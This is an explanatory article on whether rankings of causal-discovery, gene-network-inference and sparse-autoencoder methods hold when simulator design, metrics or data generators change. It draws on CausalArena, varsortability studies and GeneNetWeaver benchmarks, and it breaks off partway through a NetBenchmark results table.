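# Testing Whether Method Rankings Survive Changes in Simulator Design

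## Simulators, known answers and what a method ranking means

Researchers often compare methods on data they simulated themselves. A simulator is a program that generates data from a structure its author chose, such as a graph of causes and effects. This structure is called the ground truth. The author gives each method the data without the structure, scores it on how much of the structure it recovers, and ranks the methods by score. Other people treat that ranking as advice on which method to use, usually on data that did not come from a simulator.

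The more a method ranking depends on the simulator's design, the less reliable it is as advice on which method to use. Changing the number of variables, the noise or some other property of the simulator can change the order of the methods. To test for this, researchers can vary the design, rerun the same methods and check whether the order holds.

Researchers simulate data because they then fully know the process behind it, which stays unknown in a study on real data (*Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data*, 2025). They can also generate as much data as their computers allow. In the fields described below, nobody can supply labels for real data, whereas a team that builds image classifiers can pay people to label photographs.

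### Causal discovery

Causal discovery means inferring from data which variables cause which. The result is a directed graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. *causalAssembly* (2023) attributes the field's reliance on synthetic data to the scarcity of real datasets with known causal relations. A typical test generates data from a structural causal model, which consists of a directed graph without cycles and, for each variable, a mechanism that computes its value from its direct causes and random noise. The method receives a table of these values and returns a graph.

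*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,200 such models, scores the returned graph in two ways. Edge F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of returned arrows that are in the true graph and recall R is the share of true arrows that the method returned. It runs from 0 to 1. Structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the arrows one would have to insert, delete or reverse to turn the returned graph into the true one, so lower is better. Suppose the true graph has 10 arrows and a method returns 8, of which 6 are right, 1 points backwards and 1 has no counterpart in the true graph. Precision is 6/8, recall is 6/10 and F1 is 0.67. The SHD is 5, from one reversal, one deletion and three insertions.

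F1 and SHD can rank methods differently. On CausalArena's synthetic models, GIES, which searches over graphs, has a mean F1 of 0.48, against 0.28 for NOTEARS, which fits all the arrows at once by continuous optimization. But NOTEARS does better on SHD, where lower is better, with 104 against 124 for GIES. SHD counts every false arrow as an error, so a method that returns few arrows can score well while missing most of the graph.

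### Gene-network inference

Uzun (2024), in *Approaches for Benchmarking Single-Cell Gene Regulatory Network Methods*, defines a gene regulatory network as a set of directed links, each from a gene or protein to another that it directly regulates. Gene-network inference tries to recover these links from gene-expression data, which record how active each gene is. Biologists know some of the links, but a complete ground truth would require a separate experiment on every gene, switching it off or making it overactive, which Uzun judges infeasible for now. *GeneSNAKE* (Hillerton, Björk and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulator for such data, illustrates how incomplete the known links are with a human network compiled from the literature that has only 8,444 links for 800 regulators. It adds that methods tested on real data often score too low to tell apart from guessing.

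Most methods in this field return a ranked list of candidate links, and the usual scores depend on its order. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked true link ranks above a randomly picked false one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is higher when the true links are concentrated near the top, and guessing gives a value equal to the share of candidates that are true. With 100 genes and 230 true links among 9,900 candidates, that share is about 0.02, so an AUPR of 0.2 would be far better than chance. *Double optimal transport for differential gene regulatory network inference with unpaired samples* also uses early precision, the share of true links among the top K, where K is the number of links in the ground truth.

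### Feature recovery by sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the internal states of a neural network represent. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Under one common hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, called a feature, and an activation is a sum of the few features active at that moment. A model can hold more features than its activations have dimensions, but their directions then overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

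A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to undo the mixture. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of numbers, one for each latent, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by that latent's learned direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. L0 is the average number of latents, or of planted features, active on one input.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore built a testbed, which is the name for a simulator, or a model with known internals, that serves to check interpretability methods. It plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They score SAEs on it with several measures, three of which matter most for what follows:

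- Explained variance is 1 minus the mean squared error of the rebuilt activations divided by the activations' total variance. It needs no ground truth, so researchers can compute it on real models too.
- MCC (mean correlation coefficient) compares directions. One takes the cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between every latent's direction and every planted one, pairs them off one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and averages over the pairs.
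- F1 treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings during which the feature was active, and recall is the share of the feature's active moments that the latent caught.

SAEs that reconstruct their inputs equally well can differ widely in how many true features they recover, so explained variance alone is not enough to compare them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and trained four types of SAE. When some features fired far more often than others, as in real models, all four types reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%.

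### What the author of a simulator decides

A simulator's author has to settle all of its properties before it can produce data, including some that nobody thinks of as choices. Hillerton and colleagues list several such decisions in older gene-network simulators. In GeneNetWeaver, the most popular one, a knockdown (the partial silencing of a gene) always has a strength of 50%. BoolODE doesn't let users specify which genes an experiment disturbs. SERGIO accepts only networks without feedback loops, although real gene networks have them. Comparing methods on SERGIO's data therefore provides no evidence about networks with loops, and a reader couldn't tell this from the resulting ranking.

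Causal discovery has a well-documented case in which an unnoticed choice in the simulator drove the results. In the smallest possible model, A causes B through B = wA + noise, so the variance of B is w² times the variance of A, plus the variance of the noise. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, drew weights with absolute values between 0.5 and 2, much as other benchmarks did. Two thirds of such weights have an absolute value above 1, which guarantees that B varies more than A. In bigger graphs the variance accumulates from cause to effect, so ordering the variables by variance nearly recovers their causal order.

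Reisach and colleagues call this agreement varsortability and define it as the share of directed paths that run from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulated graphs. They wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On these data it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, another continuous-optimization method. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, the simple method did no better than a random ordering, and NOTEARS also did far worse than before. On a real dataset about protein signalling, varsortability was 0.57, close to the chance level of 0.5. The pattern in the simulated data came from the habit of drawing weights independently from a convenient range, and was probably unintentional.

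Researchers can also make choices that unfairly favor one method. In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) invented a prediction method with no expected advantage over its competitors and showed how easily questionable research practices made it look superior. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) observe in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* that the people who propose a new method often devise the simulated data that test it, so the usual way of working creates a temptation to use such practices.

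### A score as a function of the simulator's factors

A factor is a property of a simulator that its author can vary, such as the number of variables, the noise level or the correlation between features. A variant is the simulator with every factor set to a particular value. Each method m has an expected score s(m, v) on each variant v. The claim that method A beats method B is incomplete without the variants on which it holds. A comparison can establish that s(A, v) is greater than s(B, v) for the variants v in some region of the space of factors.

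People who test optimization algorithms have worked this way for some time. Smith-Miles and Muñoz, in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, build on a framework from 1976 that predicts an algorithm's performance from measurable properties of the problem. They call the region where they expect an algorithm to do well its footprint. They object to the standard practice of reporting one average over a test suite because the average hides where an algorithm is weak.

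A small invented example illustrates most of the difficulties. Suppose the only factor is r, the correlation between features. Method A scores 0.90 − 0.50r and method B scores 0.75 − 0.10r. A scores higher when features are uncorrelated, but its score falls faster as correlation rises.

| r | Score of A | Score of B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.775 | 0.725 | A |
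| 0.375 | 0.7125 | 0.7125 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | B |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.65 | B |

The lines cross where 0.90 − 0.50r = 0.75 − 0.10r, which gives r = 0.15/0.40 = 0.375. This is a ranking reversal, meaning that A beats B on one variant and loses to it on another, with both differences larger than noise.

Averaging over many values of r doesn't settle which method is better, because the result depends on the range. Averaged evenly over r from 0 to 0.5, A wins by 0.775 to 0.725, but averaged over r from 0 to 1, B wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The winner changes when the upper end of the range passes 0.75, so whoever chooses the range can determine the winner, perhaps without knowing it.

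How the conditions are weighted matters as much as their range. Bartoš and colleagues note that a benchmark assembled from several earlier studies can average over all conditions or over studies, and either choice can distort the result. Suppose one study contributes eight conditions at r = 0.1 and another contributes two at r = 0.9. Averaged over the ten conditions, A ranks first, with 0.77 to B's 0.724. If each study counts equally, the same runs put B first, with 0.70 to A's 0.65.

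A factor can reverse a ranking only if it affects some methods more than others, which is called an interaction. A factor that makes the task harder for all methods by the same amount lowers their scores without changing their order. Li and colleagues measure the interaction by taking a method's score in one category of a factor, subtracting the method's own average and the category's average, and adding back the overall average. If the invented benchmark contains only r = 0 and r = 0.5, the interaction at r = 0 is +0.05 for A and −0.05 for B, and the signs swap at r = 0.5. A's average lead is 0.05, so A leads by 0.15 at r = 0 and trails by 0.05 at r = 0.5.

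Crossings like this occur in practice. When Li and colleagues increased the number of variables from 10 to 100, the F1 of CauScale, a pretrained method designed for large graphs, rose from 0.35 to 0.48, while that of TabCausal, also pretrained, fell from 0.56 to 0.36. A user choosing between these two should therefore prefer TabCausal for 10 variables and CauScale for 100. A third method, FoundCause, scored highest at both sizes (0.67 and 0.56), so the top method in a ranking can stay the same while methods below it swap places.

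Scores can also change a lot without changing which method ranks first. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features fire equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them instead of 43%. The average number of active features was 20 in both cases, so only the spread of the firing probabilities changed. TopK ranked first in both settings, so the difference doesn't affect the choice of TopK over the other three, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how much of a model's structure an SAE will find.

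### Seeds, variants and real systems

"Does the ranking hold?" can mean three different things, and researchers need different evidence for each.

A claim that a ranking survives can mean that the ranking holds across seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random draws, and a new one gives fresh data from the same variant, a fresh starting point for the method, or both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train with five seeds at each setting, and Li and colleagues average five replicates of each causal model. Repetition shows only whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, which many simulation studies fail to report. At r = 0.1, A beats B by 0.85 to 0.74. A thousand seeds there would make that result more certain but would not reveal that B wins at r = 0.6, by 0.69 to 0.60.

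Testing whether a ranking holds across simulator variants requires changing the simulator's factors and comparing the resulting rankings, for instance with Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) recommends more than one data-generating mechanism for a similar reason, and allows completely unrealistic ones that push a method until it fails. It also argues that if performance is acceptable and does not vary with a factor, whoever ran the study is unlikely to have picked a lucky setting of that factor. That is reasonable for the settings tried, but it does not apply to a factor that stayed fixed throughout.

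If a user could measure r in the real data and found it to be 0.2, the crossing would not matter, because the user would pick A and ignore the averages. Often, though, only some of the factors can be measured. Bartoš and colleagues give the example of missing data, where an analyst can see the sample size and the share of missing values but usually not the process that made them go missing. The problem is worse for language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know how many features a real model has, or how correlated and superposed they are, and that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to model. Because of such phenomena, a ranking could hold on every variant of a simulator and still fail on a real system. In CausalArena, the leader on synthetic data does not lead on the real datasets.

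## How rankings of causal discovery methods change with the data generator

Every causal discovery method relies on assumptions about how the data arose, and it tends to score well when the generator satisfies them. If two variables are correlated, the data alone usually fit an arrow in either direction, so a method needs a further assumption to choose one. Whoever designs the generator decides whether effects are linear, whether the noise is Gaussian and how dense the graph is, and these choices favor some methods over others.

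Causal discovery methods make very different assumptions about the data. PC, one of the oldest, tests which variables become independent when others are held fixed, and removes the arrows between them. Its usual test measures linear correlation, so it can miss nonlinear dependence. LiNGAM assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise, which together make the direction of an arrow identifiable. NOTEARS also fits linear effects, but it minimizes squared error and doesn't use the shape of the noise distribution. Pretrained methods are neural networks trained on many simulated datasets with known graphs. Their assumptions are implicit and come from the simulators that produced the training data.

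### The design of CausalArena

In CausalArena, Li and colleagues ran 18 methods on three families of causal models:

- The 1,000 synthetic models have variables without names or meanings. They cover ten types of graph and five sizes, from 10 to 100 variables, with 20 models for each combination. Their mechanisms come from 16 families, including linear functions, polynomials and small decision trees.
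- The 100 semantic models describe practical processes. One follows a single home on a day of wildfire smoke. Smoke outside affects the reading of an official monitor, a high reading can trigger an alert, and the alert affects how long people stay outdoors.
- The 100 formula models contain scientific equations. One computes air pressure at sea level from the pressure, height and temperature at a weather station. The equation itself has no noise, so all randomness enters through the inputs and the instruments.

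The semantic and formula models are small, with 16 to 25 variables each. AI agents drafted them in stages, and people and language models reviewed the work.

All methods received the same 1,000 rows of data per model, nearly always ran with default settings, and had to return a directed graph. Li and colleagues averaged each method's score over five replicates of a model and then over the models in a family. They also made a second version of the data in which 200 of the 1,000 rows came from interventions, where the simulator forced a variable to a certain value. Only seven of the methods can use such rows.

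One of the 18 methods is a control that should do badly because it has no information about which way the arrows point. It puts the variables in random order, regresses each one on those before it, and returns an arrow for every nonzero coefficient.

### Where the ranking moved and where it held

The table gives the mean F1 of 12 of the methods on data without interventions.

| Method | Type | Synthetic | Semantic | Formula |
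|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | pretrained | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal | pretrained | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES | graph search | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM | pretrained | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| CauScale | pretrained | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| IGSP | graph search | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| CDIS | graph search | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| SDCD | continuous optimization | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
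| AVICI | pretrained | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| NOTEARS | continuous optimization | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Random control | regression | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| LiNGAM | functional assumptions | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

CauScale beats AVICI on synthetic models (0.41 to 0.32) but loses to it on formula models (0.21 to 0.33). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because each gap is more than eight times its standard error. Estimated from the spread of scores across models, the standard errors are about 0.006 for the first gap and 0.014 for the second.

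Part of the reversal comes from graph size rather than from the scientific equations. On synthetic models with 20 variables, about the size of the formula models, AVICI scores 0.40 and CauScale 0.39. With 100 variables, AVICI falls to 0.16 while CauScale rises to 0.48, so CauScale's lead in the synthetic average comes from the larger graphs. But AVICI leads by 0.12 on the formula models, where size alone would predict a near tie, so something else about those models must matter too.

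Other reversals remain after matching for size. IGSP, which searches over orderings of the variables, beats SDCD by 0.45 to 0.39 on synthetic models with 20 variables. It loses to SDCD on semantic models (0.31 to 0.36) and on formula models (0.21 to 0.28).

The random control ties NOTEARS on synthetic models. On semantic models it beats NOTEARS, with an F1 of 0.25 against 0.20, and also beats four other methods, including LiNGAM. NOTEARS did learn something, since 36% of the arrows it returns on semantic models are correct, against 20% for the control. Its F1 is lower because it returns so few arrows that it finds only 14% of the true ones, while the control finds 38%.

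The top of the ranking is much more stable. FoundCause has the highest F1 in all three families. Within the synthetic family, it also leads on each of the ten graph types, five sizes and 16 mechanism families, and on all 14 noise families for which Li and colleagues report scores. FoundCause, TabCausal, GIES and CDFM are the top four methods in every family. The choice of family therefore doesn't affect which method ranks best for observational data, but it does affect whether CauScale ranks above AVICI.

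Li and colleagues scored FoundCause's output with both its official decision rule and a fixed cutoff of 0.5, and reported the cutoff results because they were better on average. That choice could matter on formula models, where FoundCause leads by only 0.05. FoundCause also cannot use interventions. On the data that include them, TabCausal leads on synthetic models (0.50) and formula models (0.53, with GIES at 0.52), while GIES leads on semantic models (0.57). The team behind CausalArena also developed TabCausal, so an independent replication would be useful.

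The lead did not carry over to real data. On 13 real datasets with published graphs, CDFM had the highest mean F1 (0.39), followed by TabCausal (0.34). FoundCause scored 0.21, about the same as the random control at 0.20. These means are rough. Three of the datasets have only four variables and three arrows, so a single arrow can change F1 a lot. FoundCause's F1 ranges from 0 on abalone measurements to 0.86 on German weather data. The gap between CDFM and TabCausal is smaller than its standard error of about 0.08. The published graphs may also contain mistakes, since they rest on expert judgment or earlier experiments.

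### When F1 and Hamming distance disagree

Changing the metric can reorder the methods as much as changing the generator. The random control and NOTEARS tie in F1 on synthetic models, but the control's structural Hamming distance (SHD) is 218, compared with 104 for NOTEARS, because the control returns many more false arrows.

On the formula models, the methods rank differently by F1 and by SHD. FoundCause has the best F1, 0.52, but its SHD of 33.4 is worse than those of TabCausal (29.5), CDIS (31.0), PC (31.1) and AVICI (31.8). PC's F1 is only 0.22. The formula models have 33.0 arrows on average, so a program that always returned an empty graph would have an average SHD of 33.0, better than FoundCause's, without finding any causes.

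Anyone who reports that a ranking changed between two generators should check whether it changed on both metrics and compare each method's structural Hamming distance (SHD) with that of an empty graph.

### Which properties of the generator matter

Li and colleagues recorded the properties of each synthetic model, so they could break the scores down by factor.

**Graph shape.** CDIS, which relies on independence tests, beats TabCausal 0.58 to 0.47 on graphs whose variables sit in layers, with arrows running from one layer to another. It loses 0.30 to 0.51 on scale-free graphs, where a few variables have most of the connections. This is probably because the layered graphs contain many colliders, which are variables with two unconnected causes. The two causes are independent until their common effect is held fixed. Search methods look for this pattern because it reveals the direction of both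 arrows.

Whether GIES or TabCausal ranks higher depends on the mechanism that generates each variable. GIES has the higher F1 on arrows into variables with linear mechanisms (0.59 vs. 0.43), but TabCausal has the higher F1 when the mechanisms are polynomial (0.48 vs. 0.42) or decision trees (0.34 vs. 0.27). LiNGAM also does relatively well on linear mechanisms, but its F1 there is only 0.13. One probable reason is that most synthetic models mix several mechanisms, so LiNGAM's linearity assumption may hold for one variable and fail for its neighbors.

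**Correlated root variables.** Causal discovery methods usually assume that root variables, which have no causes in the graph, are independent. This holds in 800 of the 1,000 synthetic models, where GIES scores 0.49 and CauScale 0.41. When a shared factor makes the roots correlated, GIES falls behind, 0.37 to 0.43, plausibly because it adds false arrows to account for the correlation. GIES still has the higher overall average because independent roots are four times as common in the benchmark.

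The methods' relative performance depends less on the type of noise than on the mechanism, with some exceptions. Occasional extreme outliers help LiNGAM relative to other methods, probably because they make the noise less Gaussian.

In a separate test on 100 causal models with 30 variables, Li and colleagues reversed the ranking of IGSP and SDCD by keeping the models the same and changing only how the interventional data were gathered. When each interventional row forced one variable to a new value, IGSP scored 0.40 and SDCD 0.38. When each row forced two to four variables at once, IGSP dropped to 0.13 and SDCD scored 0.39. IGSP's tests need enough rows for each intervention, and forcing several variables together probably left too few.

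The number of rows matters less for which method ranks first, since FoundCause led at every sample size from 100 to 10,000. However, CauScale's score peaked at 0.41 and then fell to 0.35 as the sample grew to 10,000 rows.

Most of these explanations are guesses that Li and colleagues made after seeing the scores. Larger synthetic graphs also mix more types of mechanism and noise than smaller ones, so a method that fails on 100 variables might be failing because of the mixture rather than the size. To separate the two effects, one would have to increase the size and keep the mixture fixed.

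### Declaring the range of generators in advance

In *CausalProfiler*, Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to state the range of their comparison, called a space of interest, before running it. This space consists of a class of causal models, a class of questions about those models, and a class of data. In practice a researcher sets the number of variables, the density of arrows, the share of hidden variables, the type of mechanism, the noise and the number of rows. The program then draws random models within those limits, and the researcher reports results for the whole space.

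This makes the choices visible but doesn't remove the problem of weighting. Panayiotou and colleagues prove that, for discrete variables with sufficiently flexible mechanisms, every dataset in the space has some chance of appearing. But the chances can be very unequal; linear models, for example, rarely appear unless the researcher asks for them. An average over the space can therefore mostly reflect the models the program draws often.

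The comparison covered three discovery methods on two spaces. Both spaces had linear effects and uniform noise, so DirectLiNGAM's assumptions held in both. GES is a graph-search method.

| Method | F1, 10–20 variables, 1,000 rows | F1, 30–50 variables, 50 rows | SHD, 10–20 variables, 1,000 rows | SHD, 30–50 variables, 50 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectLiNGAM | 0.60 | 0.20 | 38 | 303 |
| GES | 0.56 | 0.18 | 59 | 225 |
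| PC | 0.34 | 0.08 | 52 | 146 |

On SHD, DirectLiNGAM falls from first place to last and PC moves to first. The order on F1 doesn't change. The larger graphs have about 120 arrows on average, so an empty graph would score about 120 on SHD and beat all three methods. PC leads on SHD because it returned few arrows. Only 18% of those were right, and PC found 5% of the true arrows. Its SHD lead is therefore weak evidence that it is the better choice for large graphs.

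The experiment also changed two factors at once, since the larger graphs came with 50 rows of data instead of 1,000. With up to 50 variables, a regression of one variable on all the others can have about as many coefficients as there are rows. The shortage of data could therefore explain DirectLiNGAM's failure even if graph size had no effect. The experiment does show that a method can fail badly on data that satisfy its assumptions, because those assumptions describe how the data are generated, not how many rows the method needs.

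Panayiotou and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on a related task, in which methods receive the graph and estimate how much one variable affects another. Two of their spaces had the same number of variables and rows and differed only in the mechanism. With linear mechanisms, DCM, which uses diffusion models, had the lowest mean error, 0.15, against 0.42 to 0.46 for the other three methods. With small neural networks as mechanisms, it had the highest, 0.028 against 0.009 to 0.016. The mechanism must therefore be responsible for DCM's change in rank. The order of the other three is less certain because one of them, VACA, crashed on 53% of the linear cases and its mean covers only the rest.

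### Studies of violated assumptions

Researchers have also deliberately violated the methods' assumptions. In *Interpretable, multi-dimensional Evaluation Framework for Causal Discovery from observational i.i.d. Data*, Velev and Lessmann (2024) ran each of 14 methods on 15,360 datasets. They varied seven factors: the number of rows, the number of variables, the graph type, the density, the share of nonlinear effects, the maximum effect strength, and whether they rescaled all variables to a common range. They used ten seeds for every combination.

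Their nonlinear effects used the ReLU function, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The proofs that certain methods can recover the graph require smooth functions, so they don't cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero. For each method, they then fitted a second model that predicted the method's score from the seven factors, to see which factors and pairs of factors mattered.

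Rescaling interacted with more of the other factors than any other factor did. This is the varsortability problem, in which the variances of simulated variables reveal their causal order. The scores of three continuous-optimization methods (GOLEM, DAGMA and NOTEARS-MLP) fell into two separate clusters, with high scores mostly from data on the original scale and low scores mostly from rescaled data. Averaging over both kinds of data would therefore misrepresent how these methods perform on either one.

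Velev and Lessmann therefore based their final ranking on rescaled data. R²-SortnRegress, a simple linear method that sorts the variables by how well the others predict them, ranked first, and AVICI scored about 10% lower. But R²-SortnRegress may itself depend on an artifact. Its sorting works if variables later in the causal order are easier to predict, and simulated data can have this property merely because the simulation's designers chose convenient weights.

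*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) compares 12 methods under eight kinds of violations of model assumptions, and its results are more favorable to continuous optimization. It found these methods resilient in the commonly used scenarios, except when the variables' scale changed. Both studies found that exception, which suggests a way to reconcile them. If the other scenarios kept the variables on the generator's original scale, the variances could have helped these methods in all of them.

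CausalArena's low scores for NOTEARS may also be due to the method's default threshold, which discards every arrow with an estimated weight below 0.3. CausalArena's linear mechanisms multiply the weights by 0.8/√k for a variable with k causes. With four causes, the factor is 0.4, so an original weight of 0.7 becomes 0.28 and falls below the threshold. Velev and Lessmann suspect the opposite problem in their own data, where several methods with the same threshold did worse as effects became stronger. Stronger effects spread out the estimated weights, so more false arrows probably passed 0.3. A default setting can thus add an assumption about the generator that is not part of the method's theory.

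Comparisons between studies are hard to interpret for the same reason. In Velev and Lessmann's ranking, AVICI does better than the other continuous-optimization methods, including NOTEARS-MLP, but on CausalArena's synthetic models NOTEARS-MLP has a higher F1 than AVICI (0.35 vs. 0.32). The two studies use different metrics as well as different generators. Velev and Lessmann combine six measures into one score, and on SHD alone AVICI is slightly ahead in CausalArena too.

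### Overlap between training and test generators

A pretrained network may have learned from thousands of datasets produced by a program very similar to the benchmark's generator. Older methods such as PC have no training data, so they can't gain an advantage this way. If the network beats PC, it may be better at finding causes in general or only better on this type of data.

Li and colleagues tested whether the pretrained methods' lead came from having trained on similar data. For each of the seven methods, they used the papers and code to list the graph types, mechanisms, noise types and root distributions included in its training. They then computed the method's lead over the average of four graph-search methods, as a percentage of that average, separately for the listed categories and the rest. If familiarity explained the lead, it should shrink on the categories missing from the training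 data.

Relative to the graph-search average, the pretrained methods did only slightly worse on unlisted categories than on listed ones. FoundCause's F1 was about 60% above that average on both sets. TabCausal's was 22% above it on unlisted categories, about 4 percentage points less than on listed ones. AVICI, which was already below the average, had the largest drop, at 6 points. Li and colleagues estimate that TabCausal's overall F1 would be about 0.48 if none of the benchmark's categories had been in its training data and 0.50 if all had been. These differences are too small to change the rough order of the pretrained methods.

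This is useful evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but the check is coarse. It depends on what the developers documented, and it looks at one factor at a time, so an unfamiliar type of noise counts as new even when the graph and the mechanisms match the training data. The three pretrained methods with the broadest documented training (FoundCause, TabCausal and CDFM) also have the highest F1 on the synthetic models. Broad training may teach a network something general about causes, or it may mean that any benchmark built from the usual graphs, mechanisms and noise types resembles the training data. The check can't fully separate these explanations, and FoundCause's poor result on real data leaves the second one open.

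The overlap will probably grow, because half of CausalArena's models are public and developers can train new methods on them. Li and colleagues hold the other half back for a leaderboard, plan to release it gradually, and ask developers to disclose whether they used the public models. As long as some models stay private, researchers can rank the methods separately on the public and private models. If a new pretrained method does much better on the public models than on the private ones, and older methods don't, it was probably trained on the public models or similar ones.

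## How rankings of gene-network inference methods change with the simulator

Gene-network inference is causal discovery applied to cells, so its simulators have to imitate chemistry as well as a graph. Building one means choosing which network to use, how genes respond to each other, which genes the simulated experiment disturbs, and how much the measuring instrument misses. Since 2009, several teams have varied some of these choices and found that the rankings of the methods changed.

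### How the simulators work

A cell copies an active gene into messenger RNA (mRNA) and then builds a protein from the copy. Some proteins, called transcription factors, turn other genes up or down. Expression data usually include only mRNA levels, not the levels of the transcription factors themselves.

GeneNetWeaver, the simulator that Schaffter, Marbach and Floreano (2011), in *GeneNetWeaver*, describe, starts by cutting groups of densely connected genes out of the known networks of yeast or the bacterium *E. coli*. It then gives every gene two equations, one for its mRNA level x and one for its protein level y:

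dx/dt = m · f − λx

dy/dt = r · x − μy

Here m is the maximum rate of mRNA production, r is the rate of protein production per unit of mRNA, and λ and μ are the rates at which mRNA and protein break down. The function f ranges from 0 (gene off) to 1 (fully on). It depends on the protein levels of the gene's regulators and is the only part of the equations that depends on the network.

Hillerton and colleagues use equations of the same form in GeneSNAKE. For a gene with one activator at protein level p, their f is α(p/k)ⁿ / (1 + (p/k)ⁿ), where α is the strength of the effect, k is the activator level that produces half that effect, and n sets the steepness. With α = 1, k = 0.5 and n = 2, activator levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 give f = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The target's mRNA settles where production equals breakdown, at x = mf/λ. If m = 1 and λ = 0.5, x is 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6. The first doubling of the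 activator multiplies the target by 2.5 and the second by 1.6, so a method that fits straight lines will describe these data imperfectly.

Noise can enter simulated data at two points. GeneNetWeaver adds molecular noise inside the equations, where a random rise in a regulator affects its targets and so carries some information about the network. Measurement noise comes afterwards, affects each reading separately and only hides the network. Single-cell instruments also miss many mRNA molecules, so an active gene can read as zero, which biologists call dropout.

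Rankings also depend on which type of experiment is simulated. A knockout switches one gene off completely, while a multifactorial experiment slightly raises or lowers the activity of all genes at once. Knockouts are more informative, but multifactorial data are more common in practice.

The main simulators make these choices differently. SynTReN (Van den Bulcke, Van Leemput and colleagues, 2006) treats mRNA as a stand-in for protein, which removes the delay between the two.

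| Simulator | Network | How several regulators combine | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneNetWeaver | parts of the *E. coli* and yeast networks | separate and joint effects | averages over many cells |
| SynTReN | parts of the *E. coli* and yeast networks | standard enzyme equations | averages over many cells |
| BoolODE | the user's own | a truth table from the user | single cells, with optional dropout |
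| SERGIO | the user's own, without loops | sum of separate effects | single cells, with technical noise added at the end |
| GRouNdGAN | the user's own, with only two layers | learned from real cells | single cells, with noise learned from real cells |

### Network structure and noise in the early benchmarks

*Benchmarking regulatory network reconstruction with GRENDEL* (2009) presented a new simulator and compared its results with those from A-BIOCHEM, an established benchmark. The relative accuracies of the methods differed significantly between the two, which the paper attributes to GRENDEL's greater biological realism. GRENDEL simulates mRNA and protein separately, unlike several simulators of the time. But realism covers many properties, and someone choosing a method needs to know which of them changed the ranking.

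Network size seems not to have affected the rankings much, at least for the best methods. In *Revealing strengths and weaknesses of methods for gene network inference*, Marbach and colleagues (2010) analyzed 29 methods from the DREAM contest, in which teams received simulated data without the networks. The best methods did consistently well on networks of 10, 50 and 100 genes. The number of regulators per gene mattered more. All methods except the winner failed to work out the inputs of genes with several regulators, so a simulator in which most genes have a single regulator would probably hide much of the winner's advantage.

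Schaffter and colleagues traced errors to specific patterns of links. In a cascade, gene 1 regulates gene 2, which regulates gene 3. Knocking out gene 1 also changes the expression of gene 3, so methods based on knockout responses tend to add a false link from 1 to 3. In a fan-out, gene 1 regulates both 2 and 3. The expression of genes 2 and 3 rises and falls together, so methods based on shared expression patterns tend to link them by mistake.

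Schaffter and colleagues tested six methods on knockout data from 40 networks of 500 genes, half from *E. coli* and half from yeast. The three that rely on knockout responses (Z-score and the methods of Pinna et al. and Yip et al.) scored significantly lower on the yeast networks, which contain more cascades. Across networks, their scores fell as the number of cascades rose, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.70. Cascades had less effect on the other three methods (CLR, ARACNE and GENIE3). This difference reduced the knockout methods' lead over CLR and ARACNE, but Schaffter and colleagues still judged them more accurate overall.

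A change in noise had a larger effect on the ranking. The method of Yip et al. won the 2008 contest, DREAM3, at all three network sizes. On the 100-gene networks of the next contest, DREAM4, it would have come seventh, with a score of 57.1 against the winner's 71.6. GeneNetWeaver supplied the networks for both contests, but DREAM3 used Gaussian measurement noise, matching the method's assumption, while DREAM4 used molecular noise plus a model of real instrument errors. Schaffter and colleagues think this partly explains the drop. The method's rank also depended on its competitors, which had changed between the contests.

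### NetBenchmark: ten methods on three simulators

By 2015, several large comparisons had each used a single simulator, and they differed on which method was best. Bellot, Olsen and colleagues (2015), in *NetBenchmark*, ran ten methods on data from GeneNetWeaver, SynTReN and a simpler simulator called Rogers. They drew ten datasets of about 150 experiments from each of five networks and added the same kinds of noise to all of them. The table gives the mean AUPR over the top 20% of possible links, ignoring direction. Random guessing scores about 0.001 or less.

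| Method | Rogers, 1,000 genes | SynTReN, 300 genes | SynTReN, 1,000 genes | GeneNetWeaver, *E. coli* | GeneNetWeaver, yeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIT | 0.177 | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.044 |
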